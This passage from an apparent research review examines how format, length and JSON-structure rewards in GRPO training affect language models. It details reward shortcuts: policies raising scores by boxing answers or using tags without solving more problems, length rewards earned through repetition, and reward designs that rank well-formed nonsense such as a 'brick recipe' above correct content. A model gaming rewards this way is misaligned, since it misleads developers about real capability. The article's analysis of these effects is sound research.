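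Once the policy uses only one format, GRPO can't compare it with the others. *Long Chain-of-Thought Compression via Fine-Grained Group Policy Optimization* (2026) found that when GRPO trained four models of 1.5 billion parameters, every answer in a group earned the same reward for between 1,584 and 2,617 of 3,200 training samples. Those counts include identical rewards from all causes, but a group written entirely in the easy format likewise gives GRPO no signal favoring the other two.

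The prompt in this experiment specified the hard format, with reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. That makes the result more surprising, because the policies moved away from their instructions. However, the check for the hard format was very strict. The closing reasoning tag had to come immediately before the opening answer tag, and the box immediately before the closing answer tag, so a line break between the tags or a full stop after the box was enough to fail. The easy format only required the output to end with a box.

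The easy format also allowed any text before the box. A policy could write a page of careful working, even inside reasoning tags, and still match the format. Convergence on this format shows that the policies stopped producing the full tag pattern (if they ever did), but not that they stopped reasoning.

### A stronger KL penalty

The last experiment used the flexible reward again to compare two KL coefficients, 0.1 and 0.3. With the weaker penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point, earned more reward and wrote shorter outputs than with the stronger one. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that a policy must be able to move away from its starting point to find the shortcut.

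The rewards in this comparison are too low for a policy that has mastered the shortcut. Over the 250 steps plotted, average rewards range from about −8 to −4. Under the paper's reward values, a policy that always used an accepted format but always answered wrongly would earn −2. An average of −4 means that at most 71% of outputs used an accepted format, and the share would be lower if any answers were right. The outputs were also still hundreds of tokens long, far longer than the direct answers of Wu and colleagues' model.

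The policy with the stronger penalty scored close to −9, the score for an unformatted wrong answer. It had avoided the shortcut but learned very little else. A useful penalty would hold back the shortcut while letting accuracy improve, and there is no sign of that in the comparison. The KL penalty can't do this directly, because it doesn't depend on whether the answers are right.

In a separate, longer run, the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply at around step 600, and then the reward jumped and the outputs became shorter. The comparison of the two penalties stopped at step 250, so we can't tell from it whether the stronger penalty would have prevented such a jump or only delayed it. The rise in KL divergence doesn't show what caused the jump either, since any large change in the policy's behaviour would increase the divergence. Sanyal and colleagues say that the extra reward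 didn't come from better answers. They base this on the accuracy table from the first experiment rather than on a correctness curve for this run.

They present a penalty coefficient of 0.1 as a stand-in for the nearly unconstrained training that is now common. But *DeepSeekMath* and *DeepSeek-R1* used smaller coefficients, and many projects use no penalty at all. The coefficients aren't directly comparable, because the rewards here span 15 points and larger rewards weaken the effect of a given coefficient. Still, neither run shows what happens without a penalty.

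Theoretical work supports the general direction of the result. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward itself pushes a policy toward a single outcome, and that a KL penalty only opposes this and needs careful tuning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a smaller KL coefficient leads to fewer distinct valid outputs when the model can't represent the ideal mixture of them. Both papers explain why a policy might settle on one kind of output, but neither implies that it will be the simplest kind.

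### When longer reasoning wins

Sanyal and colleagues describe their principle as universal, but experiments that Wu and colleagues published five months earlier include a counterexample. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen models on worked examples in four formats: a direct answer, brief reasoning, code and long reasoning. The models then used direct answers most often and long reasoning least often, however hard the question was. Next, Wu and colleagues trained the models with GRPO, rewarding only correctness. The models converged on long reasoning within about ten steps.

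Here long reasoning, the most elaborate format, prevailed from the weakest starting position because it produced more right answers. When Wu and colleagues told their finished 7-billion-parameter model which format to use, it solved 91.8% of GSM8K with long reasoning and 22.9% with direct answers. In the formula above, the score of the format with the highest reward keeps rising, and starting out rare only slows the rise. The score of any format with below-average reward falls. The fine-tuning stage helped by making long reasoning common enough for GRPO to sample it.

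Sanyal and colleagues' experiments support a narrower version of the principle for models of up to 12 billion parameters. When several formats earn the same reward, training tends to settle on one that the policy already produces often or can easily learn. When a harder format earns an additional reward, the policy tends to learn it later. The researchers acknowledge that this order might change in much larger models, for which all three formats could be trivial. The experiments don't establish an intrinsic preference for less reasoning, since the rewards were for tags and boxes. No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026.

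Other experiments do show policies losing the reasoning itself. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) trained a model on questions about images and let easy questions dominate a longer final stage. The model's reasoning shrank to a nearly fixed template of about 10 tokens. Accuracy fell from 71.2% to 68.6% on tests of visual perception and from 56.5% to 44.3% on tests that needed more reasoning. The policy presumably gained little from reasoning on the easy questions, so training did little to preserve it.

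A reward for brevity can have the same effect more directly. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that rewarding the shortest reasoning reduced its length to zero. A second design, which penalized reasoning that was too short or too long, still cut the length by 60% and lowered the AIME score by more than 25 points. The final design used a one-sided penalty with no target length.

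A policy can also learn to reason only when a question calls for it. In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained only the token that determines whether the model reasons before answering. For each question, they forced half of the rollouts to reason and the other half to answer directly, so neither option could disappear from the training data. The reward for each option depended on how many of its rollouts were right, with a small bonus for direct answers.

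Even before this reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had some ability to recognize easy questions. Kim and colleagues had fine-tuned it on examples of both direct answers and reasoning, and used the probability it gave to a direct answer to decide which questions needed reasoning. Of 500 mathematics problems, it answered 62 directly and got 93.6% of those right. Its overall accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 83.6% for the original model, which reasoned about every problem.

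## Mathematics trained on format alone

Sanyal and colleagues rewarded both correctness and format in their first experiment. Other researchers have trained models on mathematics problems with a format reward alone. In one set of experiments, accuracy rose almost as much as it did with a correctness reward, but in a much smaller experiment it fell almost to zero.

### Format alone nearly matches correctness

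In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained six open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They prompted each model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, using the typesetting command \boxed{}. The format reward was 1 if the output contained a box with valid mathematics, and 0 otherwise. SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, checked the contents, so 3/2 passed while an empty box or "x +* 2" failed. The comparison runs used a correctness reward instead.

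The main runs used GRPO on 17,000 problems, mostly from competitions, with eight rollouts per prompt. Xin and colleagues then tested the models on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (another American competition), and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

For the first 15 steps, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model improved just as fast with the format reward as with the correctness reward. These steps accounted for about 85% of the total gain. The format-only run had barely improved further after 100 steps.

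The table gives each model's average score on the three tests. The last column is the format-only gain as a share of the gain from correctness.

| Model | Before training | Correctness | Format only | Format and length | Format-only share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 77% |
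| OctoThinker 8B (based on Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 59% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 101% |
| Mathstral 7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 44% |

The result is strongest for the Qwen models and DeepSeekMath, which could initially answer almost nothing in the required format. For OctoThinker and Mathstral, much of the gain came only with a correctness reward.

Small differences in these averages mean little. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions but counts for a third of each average, so one question moves it by 1.1 points.

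### How boxing answers raises a score

A policy can score higher without solving more problems. Suppose it gets 60 of 100 problems right both before and after training, and training changes only how often it boxes its answers. The "strict" scores below come from an extractor that reads only boxed answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a right answer in the output | 60 | 60 |
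| Outputs with a boxed answer | 50% | 95% |
| Score with a strict extractor | 30 | 57 |
| Score with an extractor that also finds unboxed answers | 60 | 60 |

If right and wrong answers are equally likely to be boxed, the strict score is the share of problems solved multiplied by the share of answers boxed. The score nearly doubles here, although the policy is no better at mathematics.

Xin and colleagues' results fit this arithmetic fairly well. In a separate comparison on MATH-500, format-only training raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 87.3% to 96.3% and accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%. If only correctly formatted answers could count as right, about 71% of them were right before training and 73% after. The additional boxed answers would then account for roughly 6 of the 8 points gained. With a correctness reward, about 78% of the formatted answers were right, which means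 that policy improved at more than boxing its answers.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports similar results. It is mainly about training on a single problem, but it also tests a reward for any output from which the grader can extract a final answer. This format reward raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 65.0%, while a correctness reward raised it to 73.6%. The format reward also increased the share of outputs with a boxed answer from 60% to 94%. If boxed outputs had been correct as often as before, this increase would have accounted for about 20 of the 29 points gained.

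In this case, however, the untrained model's outputs without a box mostly contained no right answer. The researchers had a second language model grade the untrained model's outputs while ignoring boxes, and it found right answers in 35.8% of them, almost the same as the 36.0% that the ordinary grader found.

Up to about 40% of this model's MATH-500 outputs ended in repeated text, compared with about 2% for a Llama model, so many of them probably never reached an answer. A model that learns to stop repeating itself and box a result will give more right answers, which is a real improvement for users but doesn't require any new mathematical skill. Training for just 20 steps with no reward, only a term that made the model's outputs more varied, raised its score to 63.4%. The researchers suspect that this gain also came from fixing the format.

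Xin and colleagues saw the same problem in their models. Early outputs contained a lot of repetition, including boxes stacked one after another, and most of it disappeared within 15 steps. Their test method probably made the improvement look larger. The main tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, which can make it repeat itself in a loop. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8% on MATH-500 with greedy decoding and 61.7% with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Format-only training raised the score by about 22 points with greedy decoding, but only 8 with the random choice.

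### Adding a reward for length

Once nearly every output has a valid box, the format reward gives GRPO almost nothing to compare. Xin and colleagues added a second reward that also needed no answers. It depends on x, the length of the output as a fraction of the maximum, and on a turning point p, normally 0.5:

R_length = 1 − (1 − x/p)² if x is at most p

R_length = 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))² if x is greater than p

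With p at 0.5, an output of half the maximum length gets a length reward of 1, one of a quarter of the maximum gets 0.75, and one of the maximum length gets −1. An output without a valid box can't get a total reward above 0, whatever its length.

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.8 with the format and length rewards, compared with 53.0 with the correctness reward alone. More than half of that lead came from two additional AIME questions. When Xin and colleagues trained on a different set of problems, the model solved 12 of the 30 AIME questions with the format and length rewards, which is the 40.0% in the paper's abstract, and 8 with the correctness reward. For OctoThinker, Mathstral and the 72-billion-parameter model, the format and length rewards did worse than the correctness reward.

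Outputs got shorter during the first 30 steps under every reward. With the length reward, they then grew by an average of 14%, and accuracy rose too. Xin and colleagues interpret the longer outputs as deeper reasoning, since words such as "wait" and "check" became more common on hard problems. But they also show an output that repeats a statement about solving the problem again, which earns a length reward without getting closer to an answer.

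Turning points from 0.4 to 0.8 gave averages between 55.4 and 57.4, so the exact shape of the reward made little difference in this range. With the turning point at 0.1, however, outputs kept shrinking and accuracy eventually fell. Xin and colleagues also tried a reward from earlier work that was given for correctness but rose steadily with length, and it caused 52.9% of outputs to hit the length limit by step 54.

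### A run in which accuracy collapsed

In 2026, a researcher working alone trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K. The prompt told the model to solve each problem step by step and put its final answer in answer tags. The researcher ran GRPO once with each of three rewards, using eight rollouts per prompt and a limit of 512 tokens. To measure accuracy separately from format, an extractor took the last number in the output, whether or not it was inside the tags.

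| Reward | Correct format, start → end | Accuracy by last number, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Right answer anywhere in the output | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both, weighted 0.3 for format and 0.7 for the answer | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

When trained on the format reward alone, the policy learned to use the tags but lost nearly all of its measured mathematical ability. It stopped using the tags when trained on the answer reward alone. Training on both rewards improved both measures, although the researcher had expected the policy to learn the easy format at the expense of the harder mathematics.

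The researcher suggests that accuracy collapsed because a fully learned format leaves all advantages near zero, with nothing to protect the policy's mathematical ability. This can explain why accuracy never recovered, but not why it fell. Most of the fall, from 0.228 to 0.060, came in the first 20 steps, while the format was still improving. Updates that made tagged outputs more likely must have changed other behavior too. Perhaps outputs with little working were more likely to reach the tags before the 512-token limit, so training reinforced them. This is a guess, because the published results don't include the outputs or their lengths.

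The size of the collapse is also uncertain, because the researcher did only one run per reward, on one very small model, with 50 test problems. The last-number extractor may have worked less well on the trained policy's outputs, for example if the policy began writing other numbers after its answer. An independent grader would have settled whether this happened, but the researcher didn't use one on the format-only run.

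### Extractors as measuring tools and as rewards

The same researcher did use an independent grader, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to compare three extractors. The model identified the final answer in each of 500 outputs. On 50 outputs that the researcher had also labeled by hand, its answers matched the labels 96% of the time, and both mismatches were due to human error.

Going by the answers that Claude identified, 28.0% of the 500 outputs were right. The three extractors would have reported very different figures for the same outputs:

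| Extractor | Accuracy reported | Share of right answers it found | Share of accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer anywhere in the output | 38.4% | 96.4% | 70.3% |
| Last number in the output | 26.6% | 91.4% | 96.2% |
| Number inside the answer tags | 9.2% | 31.4% | 95.7% |

The first extractor counts an output as right even if the answer appears in the working only by chance. The third misses most right answers because the untrained model often leaves out the tags. Taking the last number is the best of the three methods, though it fails on a sentence such as "Mike pays $3 every 7 days."

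The researcher then trained the model once with each extractor as its correctness reward.

| Extractor used for the reward | Accuracy by Claude, greedy decoding | Accuracy by last number, sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46% | 26.5% |
| Right answer anywhere | 46% | 34.3% |
| Last number | 32% | 32.5% |
| Number inside the tags | 48% | 28.2% |

On the greedy test, the most accurate extractor produced the worst policy when used as a reward. The researcher takes this as a counterexample to the idea that the best measure makes the best reward. But the test had only 50 questions, so the scores of 32% and 46% are 16 and 23 right answers, a gap that could easily be chance. On sampled outputs, the last-number reward improved accuracy. These runs don't establish any ranking of extractors as rewards.

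A real run shows the effect of boxing, with tags in place of boxes. When the reward depended on the number inside the tags, accuracy measured by that number rose from 10% to 27%, while use of the tags rose from 42% to 89%. Accuracy measured by the last number in the response rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen a large improvement that was mostly tagging.

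### What else the reward strengthens

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a format reward with several others, including rewards for wrong answers and random rewards, across ten models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Their format check was looser than that of Xin and colleagues because it accepted any box that wasn't empty.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. After 300 steps, it had gained 13.8 points with the format reward, 24.1 with rewards for wrong answers, 21.4 with random rewards and 29.1 with rewards for correct answers. The length of training may explain why the format result looks much weaker than that of Xin and colleagues. At step 150, the format-only policy scored 71.4%, close to the 72.6% they reported. Its 13.8-point gain at step 300 puts it at 63.2%, so it seems to have lost about 8 points in the second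 half of training. The policy rewarded for correct answers stayed at about 78%.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code while solving a problem and then writes what the code would output, although it cannot run it. Before training, 65% of the model's answers used code reasoning. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. By step 150 of format-only training, the share with code rose to 93%. About three-quarters of the net gain came from problems on which the model had switched from words to code.

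The switch to code could have merely accompanied another improvement, such as finishing the answer, so Shao and colleagues tried changing the use of code directly. When they made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", it scored 64.4%. When they gave the format reward only to outputs that didn't contain the word "python", training no longer improved the model. This doesn't rule out a benefit from boxing answers, because giving up code, the model's better method, could have cancelled that benefit.

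The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also benefited from the format reward, but the Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from most rewards that ignored correctness, and some got worse. OLMo2-7B-SFT lost accuracy with the format reward. It already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without. The model gained 8.9 points when the reward also required it to avoid Python.

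OctoThinker is a Llama model with an additional stage of training before reinforcement learning, so it may already have had useful behaviors that the ordinary Llama models lacked. This could reconcile the Llama results with OctoThinker's gain from format alone in experiments by Xin and colleagues.

### How much was there before training

The size of all these gains depends on the starting score, which was easy to change. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reports that one worked example in the prompt raised the same untrained model's score from 51.0% to 75.4%, which is higher than the format-only policy scored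 in either set of experiments. The choice of example mattered, since four official examples raised the score to only 59.2%.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this criticism more general after reviewing seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers reported lower starting scores than official or standardized evaluations of the same models, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one. They argue that better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could have produced the same gains. A format-only run is therefore a useful control. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) compared a reward for confident answers with a format-only reward. The confidence reward generally did better, so format didn't explain all of the improvement in those experiments.

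Memorized test problems are another possible source of the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) retested random and incorrect rewards and attributes unreliable results to contamination, meaning that test problems had appeared in the model's earlier training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches Qwen models for the layers that retrieve memorized answers. It treats a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards, but a model that had only learned to finish its answers could show the same pattern.

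Contamination can't easily explain all of the format-only gain. On three test sets that Xin and colleagues consider free of contamination, the 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 5.2 to 14.6 with the format reward and to 16.3 with the correctness reward. Shao and colleagues found less improvement on AIME 2025, which is newer than their models' training data. Rewards other than correctness changed the score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points, compared with a 10.3-point gain from the format reward on AIME 2024.

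Clipping in GRPO is an additional explanation for the results with random rewards. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues show that clipping can strengthen behavior that is already common, even when the rewards carry no information. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that training on such rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Format rewards do carry information, so they don't depend on clipping. When Xin and colleagues turned it off, their model still reached an average of 55.0 with the format and length rewards.

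### Why the two results differ

The strictness of the format check probably isn't the main reason that accuracy rose in one case and collapsed in the other. Accuracy rose both when Xin and colleagues required valid mathematics in the box and when Shao and colleagues accepted anything. A stricter check can even do harm. *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes a format reward that allowed fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer, to stop the model from continuing with gibberish. This reward led to early collapse and much lower accuracy.

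Part of the difference comes from the last-number extractor in the small experiment, which ignored the tags, so learning to use them couldn't raise the score. This explains why the score didn't rise, but not why it fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

The starting models also differed greatly. Qwen2.5-Math 7B got 94.0% of the MATH-500 problems right at least once in 64 attempts, both before and after format-only training. Many of its failures came from repetition that a format reward helped to remove. The 0.5-billion-parameter model was tested on much easier problems, yet by Claude's grading, only 28% of its sampled answers and 46% of its greedy-decoded answers were right before training. Xin and colleagues expect their method to do little for a weak model.

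GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so a format reward also strengthens whatever else tends to appear in well-formatted outputs. For Qwen2.5-Math, this included finished solutions and effective code reasoning, while for OLMo2-7B-SFT it included code that made answers worse. The collapsed run may be a more extreme case of this effect, but nobody has tested that by training the small model with boxes or Qwen2.5-Math with answer tags.

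## JSON output: valid syntax before right content

A box or a pair of tags takes up only a small part of an output, but in JSON the format runs through all of it. JSON is a text format for exchanging data between programs. It puts each value under a named key, inside braces and square brackets. A schema describes the JSON that a program expects, including which keys it requires and whether each value should be text, a number or a list. A cooking app might ask a model for a pancake recipe with three keys: a list of ingredients, a list of steps and a number of calories. This output satisfies that schema:

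```
{
  "ingredients": ["3 bricks", "1 litre of paint"],
  "steps": ["Stack the bricks.", "Paint them."],
  "calories": 12
}
```

A JSON output can be wrong throughout and still parse, meaning that standard software can read it. It can also have every required key and the right type of value under each. A pancake recipe with entirely correct content doesn't parse if its last brace is missing.

Real models make the same kind of mistake. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models extract data from images into a given schema. In one example, a model given a densely printed document produced output that followed the schema completely but had every value wrong.

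### Five reward components for a recipe

Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write recipes as JSON. They used GRPO with LoRA for 250 steps on recipes from the website Food.com. Their additive reward has five components:

| Component | What it measures | Score | Weight | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The output parses as JSON | 0 or 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
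| Structure | Every required key is present | 0 or 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Format | 0.5 for a code block, 0.3 for labelling it as JSON | 0 to 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Correctness | Overlap with a reference recipe | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length | A penalty of 0.1 outside a set range | −0.1 or 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The correctness component is an F1 score, which is high when the output contains most of the reference's words and few others. It gives partial credit, unlike the all-or-nothing correctness rewards in mathematics.

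The highest possible total is 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.9. An output with perfect form and worthless content gets 2.4, or 83% of the maximum. In practice, good content earns less than the remaining 0.5, because a good recipe rarely uses the same words as the reference. Raising the overlap from 0.4 to 0.6 adds only 0.1 to the total, while fixing a missing brace adds 1.0.

A recipe that is right in both form and content still gets the highest score, but this reward ranks some bad outputs above better ones. A correct recipe without its last brace gets at most 1.9, while the brick recipe, in a labelled code block, gets 2.4.

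### Did the order emerge?

The validity reward rose quickly during the first 100 steps and then levelled off. The correctness reward rose more gradually over the remaining 150. Hu and Wu call this an emergent curriculum, meaning that the policy learned syntax before content although no one scheduled that order.

They also write that they gave validity and structure higher weights so that the model would learn syntax first, and that the curriculum "arises solely from reward weighting". The run shows that syntax came first under these weights, but not whether the weights caused the order or syntax was easier to learn. Finding out would require repeating the run with equal weights, or with a higher weight on correctness.

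The two-switch model, a toy model, suggests that training would still produce valid syntax before right content if the two rewards had equal weight, because a twofold difference in weight has little effect compared with a large difference in starting success rates. The recipe run doesn't test this prediction.

Hu and Wu also suggest that when very few outputs parse, the gradient from validity is much larger than the gradient from correctness, so it dominates the update. They did not measure either gradient. In the two-switch model, however, a component that rollouts rarely earn has a small gradient, so their explanation fits a policy that already writes valid JSON fairly often. Their policy may well have done so, since 72.1% of the same model's outputs parsed after ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples.

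### What the ablations leave out

Hu and Wu removed validity, structure and format in turn to see what each component contributed. Their content score combines word overlap with a rating from GPT-4-Turbo, which they told to ignore minor formatting differences. All figures are percentages.

| Training | JSON validity | Structural accuracy | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 72.1 | 65.4 | 80.0 |
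| All five reward components | 92.1 | 89.7 | 84.5 |
| Without validity | 68.3 | 85.2 | 83.0 |
| Without structure | 90.5 | 45.6 | 85.0 |
| Without format | 88.2 | 87.1 | 84.2 |

Removing the validity or structure component from the reward caused a large drop in the measure it targets, so the policy learned what each of these components rewarded. The content score hardly changed. Compared with training on worked examples, training with the full reward raised validity by 20 points and content by 4.5.

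Hu and Wu report no ablation that removes the correctness component of the reward, so we can't tell whether that component contributed anything to the 4.5 points. The format-only experiments in mathematics show that a reward can raise a content score even if it ignores content, by getting the model to finish its answers. Hu and Wu also interpret their ablations as evidence that moderate changes in the validity weight make little difference, but they only tested removing it entirely.

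An output can count as structurally accurate even if it isn't valid JSON. Without the validity reward, 85.2% of outputs counted as structurally accurate but only 68.3% parsed, so at least 16.9% passed the structural check but didn't parse. The structure reward has the same weakness, because it only checks that the required keys occur somewhere in the output.

For two further tasks, tool use and grade-school mathematics in JSON, the published results cover only syntax. The trained model produced valid JSON for 88.9% of the mathematics problems, but the results don't include how many of its answers were right. The researchers inspected 100 failed outputs by hand, and the trained model's failures among them were mostly valid JSON with the wrong values.

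These figures are averages over three runs, but they should be read with some caution because the paper contradicts itself. It gives the maximum reward as 3.2 in one place, which doesn't match its reward weights. It also reports results for a PPO baseline trained with LoRA but later lists that baseline as missing.

### Partial credit for almost valid JSON

The validity reward above is all or nothing, which gives a policy little to learn from when the schema is difficult. In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on about 37,000 schemas, many of them deeply nested. Their validator scores each output as the share of its tokens that are correct under the schema. If the output doesn't parse, the validator splits it at the error and scores what it can. Two broken outputs can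 get different scores, so a group with no valid output can still produce a training signal. A learned reward model also contributes to the advantage.

Most of these tasks accept any JSON that fits the schema and don't require specific content, so the validator's reward is close to the intended task. In the recipe experiment, the same kind of reward was a shortcut. Even in these tasks, the model could raise its score by adding correct tokens instead of fixing wrong ones. An output with 10 wrong tokens out of 20 scores 0.5, and adding 80 correct tokens in optional fields would raise the score to 0.9.

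Lu and colleagues also tested whether the models could answer ordinary questions in JSON. They used GSM8K, MATH-500, MMLU (a broad knowledge test) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). An answer had to be correct and fit the schema. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Schema tasks | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 36.5 | 95.9 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 85.0 |
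| Fine-tuned on examples | 60.6 | 89.5 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 84.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 79.7 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 70.7 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 28.5 | 81.0 | 35.4 | 62.4 | 79.3 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 56.5 | 82.9 | 44.4 | 61.5 | 78.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 84.2 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 78.2 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the schema scores of both models, but some question-answering scores rose and others fell. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 5 points on GSM8K, and the smaller one lost more than 4 on MMLU. The gains in mathematics may partly come from fewer unreadable answers, as the researchers suggest. The MATH-500 scores are also hard to trust, because the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.6% and GPT-4o, a far stronger model, scored 41.4%.

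A shorter experiment on the 3-billion-parameter model measured the effect of each part of the method. After 10,000 samples, training with a pass-or-fail check had raised the schema score from 28.5% to 31.2%. Adding the fine-grained validator, which gives partial credit, brought it to 35.6%. Letting the model plan by writing comments about the structure while it produced the JSON helped much more, bringing the score to 44.9%. On MATH-500, the pass-or-fail version scored highest of the three, at 39.4%.

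### Half the reward for the right length

Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn manufacturing records into JSON. An output that doesn't parse gets 0. Otherwise the reward is

R = (matching fields / all fields + shorter length / longer length) / 2

where "all fields" counts every key in either the output or the reference, and the second fraction compares the lengths of the two. An output of the right length with every value wrong scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. The policy also gets a separate reward of 0 or 1 for putting its reasoning and answer in the right tags.

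The paper doesn't define "length", and how easily a policy could exploit this depends on the definition. If it means the number of characters, the policy has to produce about as much text as the reference. If it means the number of top-level keys, any object with three keys gets the full 0.5, including the brick recipe. The algorithm replaces a length of zero with 1, which is some evidence for the second meaning, since even an empty JSON object has two characters.

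The matching half of the formula may provide little training signal on nested data. As written, it compares whole top-level fields, so one wrong word inside a section makes the whole section a mismatch. In a group where no field matches, the outputs that parse differ only in their length ratio. Halving that ratio's weight wouldn't help, because the published advantage depends only on a rollout's rank within its group.

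The finished model matched 62.4% of fields on average, compared with 41.4% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and 42.9% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. But Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned it on worked examples after the reinforcement learning, and they report no field score from before the fine-tuning, so the result can't show whether the policy had learned to match lengths or to fill in the right values during reinforcement learning.

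### A multiplier on the content score

Feng and colleagues gave no separate reward for form. In their gated design, an output that doesn't parse gets −0.1, and any other output gets

R = α × (field accuracy)²

where field accuracy is the share of the reference's fields that the output reproduces. The multiplier α is 1.0 if the output fits the schema and 0.8 if it is valid JSON but doesn't fit. With no right values, the reward is 0 whatever the schema check finds.

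The four designs treat two of the recipes from the start of this section very differently:

| Reward | Brick recipe, valid JSON | Right recipe, last brace missing | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Wu | 2.4 | At most 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Lu and colleagues, validator only | 1 | Partial credit | 1 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, without tags | Up to 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Feng and colleagues | 0 | −0.1 | 1 |

All four rank the bricks above the unreadable recipe, unless the bricks lose their length score. But with the multiplier, the difference is only a tenth of the maximum reward, and the rest depends on content.

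Even so, training improved form far more than content. Feng and colleagues used 14,000 examples to train an internal 3-billion-parameter model that can read images:

| Training | Fits the schema | Fields right | Whole output right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 45.6% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, 14,000 examples | 72.0% | 47.1% | 4.9% |
| Worked examples, 14,000 | 81.3% | 54.9% | 6.5% |
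| Worked examples, 50,000 | 85.8% | 56.5% | 7.1% |
| Worked examples, 50,000, then reinforcement learning | 86.6% | 56.9% | 6.9% |

Reinforcement learning from the untrained model added 13.3 points to schema validity and 1.5 to field accuracy. The multiplier still makes the schema worth learning. For an output with 45.6% of its fields right, fitting the schema raises the reward by a quarter, as much as raising field accuracy to 51% would. Fitting the schema may be much easier for a policy that can't yet read the small print in an image.

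The researchers suspect that the model's ability was the limit, because it learned more from stronger models' worked examples than from its own samples. Their results support this, since the same number of worked examples raised field accuracy by 9.3 points. The changed reward no longer gave credit for well-formed nonsense, but it couldn't supply correct answers that the model seldom produced.

Even with the multiplier, a policy could also fill in every optional field with a guess and lose no reward, as long as the schema allows those fields. Field accuracy counts only how many of the reference's fields the output gets right, so extra fields don't lower it.

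### Guaranteeing the syntax instead

Constrained decoding enforces valid syntax during generation, so training doesn't have to. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid output. It sets the probability of all others to zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and samples the next token from them. Suppose the model has just written the "calories" key and gives a 60% probability to starting a number and 40% to starting a string. The schema requires a number, so the program blocks the string and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.6.

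If the program applies such a constraint to every training rollout, all completed rollouts have valid syntax and the required keys. Rewards for those properties are then equal across the group and cancel out of the advantage, so the update depends on differences in content. The model may not learn the syntax this way, so it would probably still need the constraint after training.

Constrained decoding does not always guarantee valid JSON. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) constrained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to valid JSON but kept a format reward, because an output can reach the token limit before its closing brace. For a small Gemma model, the constraint made invalid output more common, so the researchers left it out. Software support also varies. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared six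 constrained-decoding systems on about 10,000 real schemas and found that the best supported twice as many as the worst.

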